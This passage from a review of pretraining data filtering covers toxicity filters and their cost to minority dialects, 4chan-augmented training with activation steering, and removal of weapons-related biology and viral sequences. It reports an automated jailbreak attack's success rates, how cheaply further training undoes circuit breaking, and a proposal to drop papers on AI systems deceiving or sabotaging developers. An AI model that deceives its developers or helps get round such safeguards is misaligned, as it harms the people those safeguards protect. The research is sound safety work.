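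Filtering also made the model worse at predicting harmless text about minorities. Before filtering, it predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well. Filtering made it worse at both, but more so for women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had been easier to predict than those about European Americans, but filtering worsened predictions for them more than for any other ethnic group in the test. Tweets in African American English already had a perplexity of about 252, compared with 118 for White-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap. Dodge and colleagues had predicted such harm from the C4 blocklist without testing it. Welbl and colleagues showed that a toxicity filter can cause it, although their heaviest filter was far more aggressive than the blocklist.

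The team's human raters agreed that filtering had made the output less toxic. But after strong detoxification, they judged that most of the continuations Perspective scored as very likely toxic were harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5. Filtering further to lower the score might mainly teach the model to avoid such words.

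Welbl and colleagues found an early sign that filtering out toxic text also makes models worse at recognising toxicity. They trained a toxicity classifier on the internal activity of each model and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The score was 0.78 for the model trained on ordinary C4 and 0.73 for the model trained on the most heavily filtered version.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern without changing the pretraining data. They tried four ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic after pretraining, such as further training on non-toxic comments or steering its output with a classifier. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

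Another method had an adjustable strength. The team tested it on pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in each dialect, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the result. With the method switched off, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on the other dialect. At the strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. People who compared the models' continuations also found that quality fell more when the opening was in African American English.

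Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Annotators often mistake African American English for abuse, and many abusive comments mention the minorities they target. A classifier trained on these labels therefore treats the dialect and the names of the groups as signs of toxicity. A pretraining filter built from such labels would do the same.

### Why Meta left toxic text in Llama 2

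Two years later, Meta decided against toxicity filtering. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that Meta did no additional filtering so that people could use the model for more tasks, such as classifying hate speech. Meta also wanted to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups, and expected the model to need fewer examples in safety training. *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open dataset, reviewed other developers' practices and concluded that Meta had apparently left toxicity to a later stage of training.

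The first two reasons fit the 2021 results, but the third has weaker support. Meta's researchers cite Welbl et al. and Xu et al. for it, but neither group measured how many safety examples a model needs. Meta's researchers also say they observed the effect themselves, but they give no figures.

The decision involved little text, by Meta's own count. A classifier gave about 0.2% of the documents a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. However, each document's score was the average of its lines' scores, so a long page with a few abusive lines would have scored below 0.5.

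Before safety training, 21% to 26% of Llama 2's responses to ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, were toxic, depending on model size. For Falcon, a rival model, the figure was 14.5% for the smaller version and 23.4% for the larger. Meta's researchers thought the lack of aggressive filtering of the training data might explain why Llama 2 did no better than its rivals, and warned developers not to deploy it without significant safety tuning.

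Meta seems to have changed its policy with Llama 3. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) list Llama 3 among the models whose developers filtered out material such as toxic or pornographic text, and note that the exact criteria are not public.

### Thirteen toxicity filters compared

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough test of toxicity filters in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, quality, toxicity and sources of the training text. Thirteen of the models used toxicity filters, which the team applied to a version of C4 without its blocklist and to the Pile, a dataset that combines web pages with books, scientific papers, code and other sources. Five of the filters removed text with a Perspective score above a set threshold,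 ranging from 0.95 down to 0.3. Another filter removed the least toxic text instead.

After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested whether it could identify toxic statements. Every model received the same fine-tuning, so any consistent difference between them should come from pretraining. The researchers also fine-tuned the models to answer questions and measured how often the models produced toxic text. The table shows the results for C4 as percentage changes from the model trained on all the data.

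| Text removed | Data left | Toxicity identification | Toxic output | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 (least toxic) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | +1.7% |

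Moderate filtering seems reasonable for a developer who mainly cares about output. At a threshold of 0.5, toxic output fell by more than a third, while identification of toxic text fell by less than 2%. At 0.3, identification fell much further, and almost all of the extra loss came from DynaHate, a hate speech dataset built in several rounds to be hard for classifiers. The experiment used two of these rounds, and on the harder one the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen it only fell from 91.1 to 90.2. Heavy filtering thus did little harm to recognition of more typical examples but a lot of harm to recognition of difficult ones, which matter most to a content moderator.

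On the Pile, a threshold of 0.3 removed about the same share of the data, but toxicity identification fell by only 2.7% and toxic output by 31.1%. Longpre and colleagues trained each version once, so some of the difference between the datasets may be due to chance.

They also tested the original C4 blocklist, which removed 21% of the data and reduced toxic output by 25.6% and identification by 1.8%. The classifier filter with a threshold of 0.5 removed slightly more text and reduced identification by the same amount, but it reduced toxic output by 35.0%. On these figures, the blocklist is the worse of the two filters, even before counting its effects on minorities.

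Removing the *least* toxic text gave the highest identification scores of any toxicity filter on all four tests. The team therefore recommends this inverse filter to developers who want a model for moderation, but the gains are small. The paper gives two sets of scores for the model trained on unfiltered C4, one to compare with the toxicity filters and one with the quality filters. Their averages nearly agree, but on one test the scores are 91.2 and 93.1. The inverse filter scored 93.2 on that test, so its apparent gain there may be noise.

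The reason question answering got worse is less clear. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered models may have suffered from having less data. Their quality-filter results suggest this isn't the full explanation, because the strictest filter left only 46% of C4 and still raised question-answering scores by 0.7%. But the low-quality text it removed may have been of little use for training. A fairer comparison would be a model trained on a random 61% of C4, which they don't report.

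Another possible reason is that the toxicity filters removed good writing. In both datasets, documents with high toxicity scores were longer than average and had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity. Books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source in the Pile, and also had high quality scores. When the team left books out of the Pile, toxic output fell by 6.2%, toxicity identification by 1.3% and question answering by 2.7%, although books made up only 7% of the data. A developer who drops books for copyright reasons may therefore unintentionally change how a model handles toxicity.

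The link between quality and toxicity also helps to explain why most of the quality filters *increased* toxic output. One filter that removed 27% of C4 raised it by 11.1%. The quality filters in Stranisci and Hardmeier's audit similarly left a higher proportion of flagged sentences in the remaining text. But when Longpre and colleagues removed the highest-quality text instead, toxic output still rose by 9.7%, so the link can't fully explain the increase.

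### Superposition and entanglement

Longpre and colleagues showed that reducing the toxic text in training data makes a model less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity. Many developers train the model further before releasing it, so Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked which base model is easiest to make less toxic afterwards. They found that it was one trained on a moderate amount of toxic text. Their explanation starts with how models represent concepts.

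At each layer, a language model turns its input into a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. If toxicity has its own direction, a researcher can measure how toxic a passage is by checking how far its point lies along that direction, and can make the output less toxic by moving the point in the opposite direction.

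However, a space with *M* dimensions can have at most *M* directions at right angles to each other. Models appear to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This makes steering less precise, because pushing a point away from toxicity also moves it along every direction that overlaps with the toxicity direction.

Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other concept. If each concept *i* has a direction *v_i* of length 1, its entanglement is

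$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

The product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions along the same line. The formula takes the absolute value because opposite directions interfere with each other as much as identical ones. For *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, with *N* greater than *M*, a result called the Welch bound sets a minimum for the highest entanglement among them:

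$$\max_i E_i \geq \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

For example, the bound for three concepts on a flat surface is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$, which they reach if their lines are evenly spaced, 60° apart. If two of the lines are 30° apart, those two concepts each have an entanglement of 0.87, but the third can lie 75° from both and have an entanglement of 0.26. One concept can therefore have a fairly clear direction of its own while the others are crowded together.

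Li and colleagues tested whether rare concepts tend to be more entangled. They trained a tiny model with four dimensions on sequences from three artificial sources. Each source had four distinct patterns, giving 12 features in 4 dimensions, for which the bound is $\sqrt{8/44} \approx 0.43$. They then made one source rarer than the others and trained the model ten times on each mixture. When the source was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As it became more common, their entanglement dropped towards the average for the other features, about 0.8. That average is nearly twice the bound, so training didn't come close to the least entangled arrangement possible.

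If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen very little toxic text will represent it in a direction that overlaps with the directions for unrelated concepts, so steering the model away from toxicity will damage its other abilities.

### Adding 4chan to clean text

To test this on a real language model, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abusive content. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so a shortage of clean text can't explain their results. The datasets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the team trained each version twice.

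Adding 4chan text had little effect on general ability. When every version was trained on the same number of tokens, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so all the models did only slightly better than chance. The models got steadily better at detecting toxic statements as the share of 4chan text increased, in line with Longpre and colleagues' results.

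The team next fitted a linear probe to each attention head, a small component that moves information between tokens, to test whether the head's activity could separate toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The model with 4chan text also had more heads with very high accuracy, which matters more because steering relies on the best heads. But probe accuracy doesn't measure entanglement, which the researchers measured only in the tiny model. That toxic text helps a real language model by untangling its concepts is therefore still a plausible guess.

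For steering, they picked the 30 best heads and shifted their activity away from the toxic direction while the model wrote, at three strengths. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output and two common forms of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The toxicity scores are Perspective ratings from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the model has become worse at predicting ordinary web text.

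| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
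| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained with 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. The gap was smallest after supervised fine-tuning, at about two points on each test. It was much larger after preference training, which barely changed the clean model but cut the other model's score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.08 to 13.02. This may be the most useful result for developers, since preference training is a standard part of making an assistant and steering is not.

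Toxic training text seems to have given a real advantage in the steering results, but a smaller one than the headline figures suggest. The 4chan model had the lowest toxicity scores under strong steering, but this also raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23 (perplexity from about 14 to 25), so it lost much of its fluency. The same setting raised the clean model's loss by less than half as much. It is fairer to compare versions with similar losses. The 4chan model under weak steering beats the clean model under medium steering on both toxicity tests and on loss. The 4chan model under medium steering has about the same loss as the clean model under strong steering, and does much better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts.

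With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then increased again, although it stayed below the clean model's level. Preference training worked best with 10% or 15%. The linear probe results don't explain why adding more 4chan text stopped helping, because the team compared only the models with 0% and 25%.

Finally, the team attacked the models with an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with 10% 4chan text. This difference of 15 requests could easily be chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded on at least 80% for both models.

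### Later tests with other data

Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea with a more ordinary source of toxic text. They took a nearly finished version of the same Olmo model and repeated the last four billion tokens of its pretraining, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter. Only 34 million of the new tokens, under 1% of the four billion, were in sentences that the filter's classifier rated definitely toxic, and another 81 million were in sentences it rated possibly toxic.

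Even this small amount made the model better at recognising toxic comments and more likely to produce them. The team also trained a version on only the non-toxic sentences from the Reddit posts, and its recognition didn't improve, so the gain came from the toxic sentences rather than the extra informal writing. In a smaller follow-up, recognition kept improving as the researchers added more toxic text.

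In a third version, the model still read the toxic tokens, but the training software left them out when calculating the loss. The model therefore wasn't trained to write toxic text, but it still had to use that text to predict the harmless words that followed. This version recognised toxicity better than the version trained normally on the same posts, and produced much less of it. So a model can learn to recognise abuse without being trained to write it, though it may still need to read it. Fine-tuning to follow instructions improved recognition in every model, so post-training may make up for some of what filtering removes.

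Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, give more indirect support. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on safe text. The others were also trained on harmful material that the team had rewritten, labelled or turned into refusals, either from the start or after 20% or 60% of training. Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful request. This counts against removal alone, but it doesn't replicate Li and colleagues' result, because none of the models were trained on unlabelled, unaltered toxic text. Some of the team also worked on *Safety Pretraining*, which developed those treatments.

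### Would the results hold for a large model?

The experiments by Li and colleagues don't settle whether developers should filter toxic text, although they describe their work as a definitive answer. Their smallest addition was 5% 4chan text, and an ordinary web crawl contains much less abuse. Welbl and colleagues report that 0.6% of the documents in C4 and 4.3% of those in GPT-2's training data had toxicity scores of at least 0.5. Developers usually have to choose between a small amount of toxic text from many sources and an even smaller amount, and Li and colleagues tested neither. The experiments by Longpre and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues are closer to that choice, and they support the finding that filtering affects how well models recognise toxic text. They don't test whether preference training works better on a model that has seen more abuse.

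Li and colleagues' toxicity scores also come from Perspective alone. Li and colleagues report their best results for strongly detoxified models, the kind on which the DeepMind raters disagreed with Perspective most often. Human ratings might show a larger or a smaller advantage for the 4chan models.

The biggest unknown is how model size affects these results. None of the models in these filtering experiments had more than 1.7 billion parameters, while Reflection used a 501-billion-parameter model for its safety training. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (2025) cites several studies in which smaller models produced less toxic text. Llama 2 shows no clear trend. The rate of toxic responses to ToxiGen was 21.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 26.1% for 13 billion, 21.2% for 34 billion and 24.6% for 70 billion.

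The argument from superposition may also weaken in larger models. As the number of concepts grows, the Welch bound approaches $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. This limit is 0.5 for four dimensions, but only about 0.03 for the 1,024 that Li and colleagues give for Olmo-1B, however many concepts the model represents. A wide model therefore has room to keep toxicity almost separate from everything else, even if it has seen little toxic text. But training may not use that room, since the tiny model's features were far more entangled than they had to be.

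Large models are also trained on far more text, and abuse is probably spread more widely than specialised scientific knowledge, so a filter will miss some of it. If a filter left toxic text in 0.1% of a dataset of 6.7 trillion tokens, the amount of English web text that Reflection kept for Beam, the model would still train on 6.7 billion toxic tokens, about three times as many as in Li and colleagues' 10% mixture. Filtering might do a large model little harm if recognition depends on the number of toxic examples, but it could do as much harm as in a small model if recognition depends on their share of the data, as the experiment with the tiny model suggests. Li and colleagues varied the number and the share together, so their results can't show which matters.

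## Experiments that remove hazardous scientific knowledge

Text that could help someone make a biological weapon is rarer than abusive text, and much of it is in scientific papers, so a filter is more likely to catch most of it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, released in August 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters, about four times as many as the largest model in the toxicity experiments.

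### Three strengths of filter

The team trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Half of the midtraining data was more web text, and the rest was mainly scientific papers, Wikipedia and practice exercises. The team included a lot of science so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for filtering to make a visible difference.

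The strong filter removed every document that the blocklist flagged, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining a classifier reviewed the flagged documents, and only 4.96% of all documents at that stage were removed. The lightest filter used the classifier with a high threshold at both stages, and removed about 1% of the pretraining documents and 2% of the midtraining documents.

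The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* gives the scores below. The biology columns show scores on two versions of the weapons-related test, with and without the answer options in the prompt. Guessing would score about 25% on both versions and on MMLU. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading. The last four rows involve circuit breaking, a post-training method.

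| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Lightest filter | 38.02% | 29.37% | 44.13% | 55.83% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% | 43.61% | 54.11% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.42% | 24.44% | 42.73% | 56.43% |
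| Strong filter, circuit breaking | 25.00% | 26.12% | 39.45% | 52.60% |
| Weak filter, circuit breaking with adversarial training | 29.95% | 23.88% | 43.52% | 58.00% |

The filters look much better on one version of the biology test than on the other. To compare them, it helps to work out how much of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing each filter removed:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{unfiltered score} - \text{filtered score}}{\text{unfiltered score} - 25\%}$$

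The strong filter removed the whole advantage when the options were hidden, but only 42% of it when they were shown. The weak filter removed 84% with the options hidden and 50% with them shown. So the claim that filtering brought the models down to chance is true only of the version with hidden options.

Exam technique probably explains part of the gap. The unfiltered model scored 73% and the strongly filtered one 49% on the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues dropped from the original test as too easy to guess. The original test may therefore have overstated how much biology the filtered model knew. The team dropped a question only if three other models all guessed the answer, so some easily guessed questions presumably remain.

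The lightest filter gives the best evidence of where the knowledge came from. It removed under 1% of the pretraining documents, yet the model lost 61% of its advantage on questions asked without answer options.

### The cost to ordinary biology

The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. Nearly all of the weak filter's apparent gain in general ability comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score fell from 63% to 47% during midtraining, so the test is very sensitive to the data mix. On the other three tests, the unfiltered model averages 59.0%, the weakly filtered one 59.2% and the strongly filtered one 58.3%.

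O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that deleting so much harmless text did so little damage. They concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. That may be right for general ability, but there is less evidence about biology. The team plots the scores for school and college biology without giving numbers, and their written claim of no apparent damage covers only abilities outside biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of that comparison because those subjects overlap too much with the weapons questions. Doctors and vaccine researchers are the most likely to miss the deleted text. The full MMLU exam includes questions on medicine and virology, but the team gives no separate scores for those subjects.

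The researchers also published a random sample of what the weak filter deleted from the midtraining data. The sample includes a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease and a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients. It also includes a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting source code. The team acknowledges that its filters probably have a high false positive rate.

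Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much filtering out one subject damages a model's knowledge of a neighbouring one. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and biology as its neighbour, and trained models of 113 million to about a billion parameters on educational web pages. Their filter removed the documents most closely related to medicine, up to a fifth of all tokens. Compared with an unfiltered model, loss on the correct answers to exam questions rose by 1.24 to 1.39 for medicine and by 0.30 to 0.49 for biology, roughly a quarter to a third as much. Loss on general subjects barely changed. A fifth of the data is a very large cut, and a narrower filter should do less damage, but it would probably still do some because the two subjects share so much vocabulary and so many facts.

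### Circuit breaking, and how long ignorance lasts

Circuit breaking changes the finished model rather than its training data. The developer trains the model further on harmless and hazardous text. This training preserves the model's internal activity on the harmless text, but on the hazardous text it pushes that activity in a direction at right angles to the original, which scrambles the model's processing of the subject. A stronger version adds adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out the unwanted knowledge and then trains the model to suppress it despite the disturbance.

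Before any tampering, circuit breaking works as well as filtering or better. The version with adversarial training matched the strong filter at 24.44% when the answer options were hidden, and beat it by eight points when they were shown. The plain version did more damage elsewhere, lowering the unfiltered model's score by five points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for an everyday scene.

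The two methods differ far more in how long they last. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and a small amount of further training undid circuit breaking, even when the training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same articles had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of papers on the removed subject, the scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. They estimated that filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards.

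O'Brien and colleagues call this resistance rather than robustness, because a filtered model would eventually learn anything given enough good data. They expect getting that data to be a bigger obstacle than the computing. The biology test and its companion datasets reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and material on real weapons would presumably be harder to assemble.

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models caught up far sooner, predicting medical papers as well as the unfiltered ones after only 100,000 to 130,000 tokens of medical training. The two results are hard to compare, because the other team measured exam answers, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the next word of a medical paper, which depends partly on picking up the style. Medicine is also a much broader subject than weapons-related biology, and the filtered models had probably learned a lot of it from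 the remaining pages. Still, the contrast suggests that the 300 million figure may not apply to filtering in general.

Glarou and Jaggi then used some of the deleted documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they ran one step in reverse, which made the model worse at predicting a batch of medical text. At the largest size, the model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical training to catch up, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. That ratio grew with model size, from three at 113 million parameters. The reverse steps also raised the increase in loss from 0.44 to 0.59 on biology and from 0.03 to 0.16 on general subjects. This method only suits developers who exclude text because it is hazardous, since a developer who leaves out a book because its author objected can hardly use it for training in reverse.

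### Supplying facts, true and false

Filtering removes facts from a model but leaves its ability to use them when they appear in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it. A filtered assistant with a search tool could therefore look up and use much of what its developer removed.

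Adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them perform much worse when they were given the abstract, because the method disrupts the processing of a subject regardless of where the facts come from. The researchers therefore recommend combining filtering with circuit breaking, although no combination they tried held up when the model had both further training and the relevant document. They also see an advantage for companies that keep their models on their own servers. Such a company could offer one filtered model to everybody and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users it has vetted.

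The team also expected that teaching a model false biology would protect it better than only leaving the hazardous material out. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers in two ways, one replacing technical details with errors that a layperson wouldn't notice and the other replacing the content with a jumble of high-school cell biology. They then mixed the rewritten papers into the midtraining data of filtered models.

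Training the models on false biology papers didn't work. They were slightly slower to learn the real biology later, as measured by the multiple-choice test, but the false papers often raised their scores on other measures. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that even false biology made the models more familiar with the vocabulary and better at guessing. They also suspect that the errors weren't consistent enough for a model to learn as a belief, because Claude had rewritten each paper separately. The failure may therefore be due more to their false documents than to the idea, which had worked for Anthropic on a smaller scale.

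### Anthropic's weapons filter

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

Accuracy on questions about weapons-related science fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because the model lost that share of its advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, code, prose, and ordinary chemistry and biology didn't fall significantly. The team tried several thresholds and chose one of them for these figures. Mathematics results were too noisy to show a pattern across thresholds. When thresholds were too aggressive, chemistry and biology scores fell most,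 as Glarou and Jaggi's results would suggest.

The unfiltered model had little relevant knowledge to begin with. It scored 33.7%, while always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the biology questions. Chen and colleagues call the model medium-sized but give no parameter count, and they don't say how much text they removed. This makes it difficult to tell whether their filter removed less knowledge than O'Brien and colleagues' filters did because it was less strict or because the weaker model had less to lose.

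Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on harmful and harmless documents that language models had written for the purpose. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of what counts as harmful, which had an F1 score of 0.96. It was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94. When they added Sonnet as a second step, filtering slightly increased the trained model's score on the weapons questions. They think real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. This failure may be their most useful finding for other developers, because it shows that a filter's score on a test set is a poor substitute for training a model and testing what it knows.

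### Biological models trained without viruses

Some models train on biological sequences instead of prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters. Such a model can help predict how a mutation will affect a protein, which is useful for designing vaccines and drugs, and possibly for making a virus more dangerous. Developers usually release these models with open weights and rely on data exclusion for safety. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, trained without a large set of viral proteins.

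In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained their own models to measure the effects of such exclusions. They used the design of ESM-2, an earlier protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They tested the models by ranking mutations by predicted effect and comparing the ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

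From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for the model trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23. Filtering therefore reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, because they could have learned more from the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues note that *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found the same trend in ordinary language models.

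The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. On the simpler task of filling in hidden letters, retroviruses accounted for over three-quarters of the drop in performance. Filtering mostly affected the viruses that the unfiltered model already handled well, which aren't necessarily the ones a safety team worries about.

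A narrow filter had more than half the effect of a broad one. In a model with 650 million parameters, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the dataset) increased the loss on viral proteins by 0.102, while removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%) increased it by 0.161. The narrow filter also had little effect on most other virus families, so developers may be able to preserve much of a model's usefulness for legitimate virology.

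Further training on the excluded families restored almost all of the lost ability, and the computing cost less than $80 for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the further training in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment would also cost under $100. But virus sequences are already in public databases, so a shortage of data, which might protect a language model, wouldn't hinder retraining here. The team trained each model only once, so small differences between sizes are uncertain.

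*ViroBench* (2026) comes from researchers who want models to understand viruses. It tests DNA and RNA models on tasks such as identifying a virus's group and the hosts it infects. Models trained on a wide range of viruses consistently beat much larger ones that were not, so excluding viral data makes models worse at this kind of work. However, the largest Evo 2 model rivalled models built for viral data, and AIDO.DNA, which was trained on no viral sequences, also did well. The researchers think AIDO.DNA learned from fragments of ancient viruses in the genomes of their hosts. If so, a filter that works by species label will miss some viral material, just as blocking a website misses text quoted from it elsewhere.

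### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues succeeded with biology, but removing toxic text has been found to sometimes make a model harder to keep safe. To explain the difference, they proposed that removal works for precise knowledge but not for propensities. They tested the claim about propensities on two assistants of 1.7 billion parameters from *Safety Pretraining*, only one of which had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. Filtering made the assistant only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and some kinds of prompt got past its safety training substantially more often than they did with the unfiltered assistant. Circuit breaking protected both assistants.

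This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. The biology models were four times as large as the assistants and, unlike them, had no post-training. One experiment counted correct exam answers and the other counted harmful replies. Removing data also does change at least one propensity, since Longpre and colleagues' filters cut toxic output by up to half. The claim about propensities is more plausible if it means that later training or determined users can undo the change.

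The hypothesis also combines two properties that could occur separately. A behaviour may depend on precise facts, and the text that teaches it may be concentrated in a small part of the training data. Weapons-related biology has both properties and rudeness has neither, so comparing them can't show which property matters.

There is some evidence that it matters how concentrated the knowledge is in the training text. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, includes a test on one of the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* models. The researchers trained it on biosecurity papers, scored each token by its influence on the exam results, and then repeated the training without the most influential 10%. Loss on the exam rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. Even within papers on the right subject, a small share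 of the text accounted for much of what the model learned. Medicine is also full of precise facts, but they are spread over a large part of the web, and in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment medical knowledge returned almost at once.

A better test would separate the two properties by trying to remove a precise fact that thousands of ordinary pages repeat, and a tendency that only a few documents teach. If the fact survived and the tendency disappeared permanently, concentration would be the better explanation, and the distinction between knowledge and propensity would matter little. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment of roughly this kind. They would remove papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its developers, in the hope of making models less inclined to do so as well as less able. Either a lasting change in inclination or a large model that kept rare, precise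 knowledge after thorough filtering would count against O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis.

The *Deep Ignorance* models don't show how a filtered assistant would behave. EleutherAI warns that they often repeat themselves, don't follow instructions and work only in English. The experiments cover one hazardous subject and use harmless substitute questions, so the scores don't directly measure how much a model would help someone building a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues report accuracy but not calibration, so their scores don't show whether a filtered model is unsure about virology or confidently wrong. They also didn't test whether a filtered model can still recognise that a request for the missing material is dangerous, or judge that helping would be wrong.

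## How models respond to questions about a removed subject

When a user asks about a subject that was left out of a model's training data, the model might decline to answer, reply that it doesn't know, or make something up. The fullest evidence comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi of Anthropic and Stanford University and Alec Radford, an independent researcher. They removed medicine from the training data and examined how the resulting models responded to medical questions.

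### Removing medicine one token at a time

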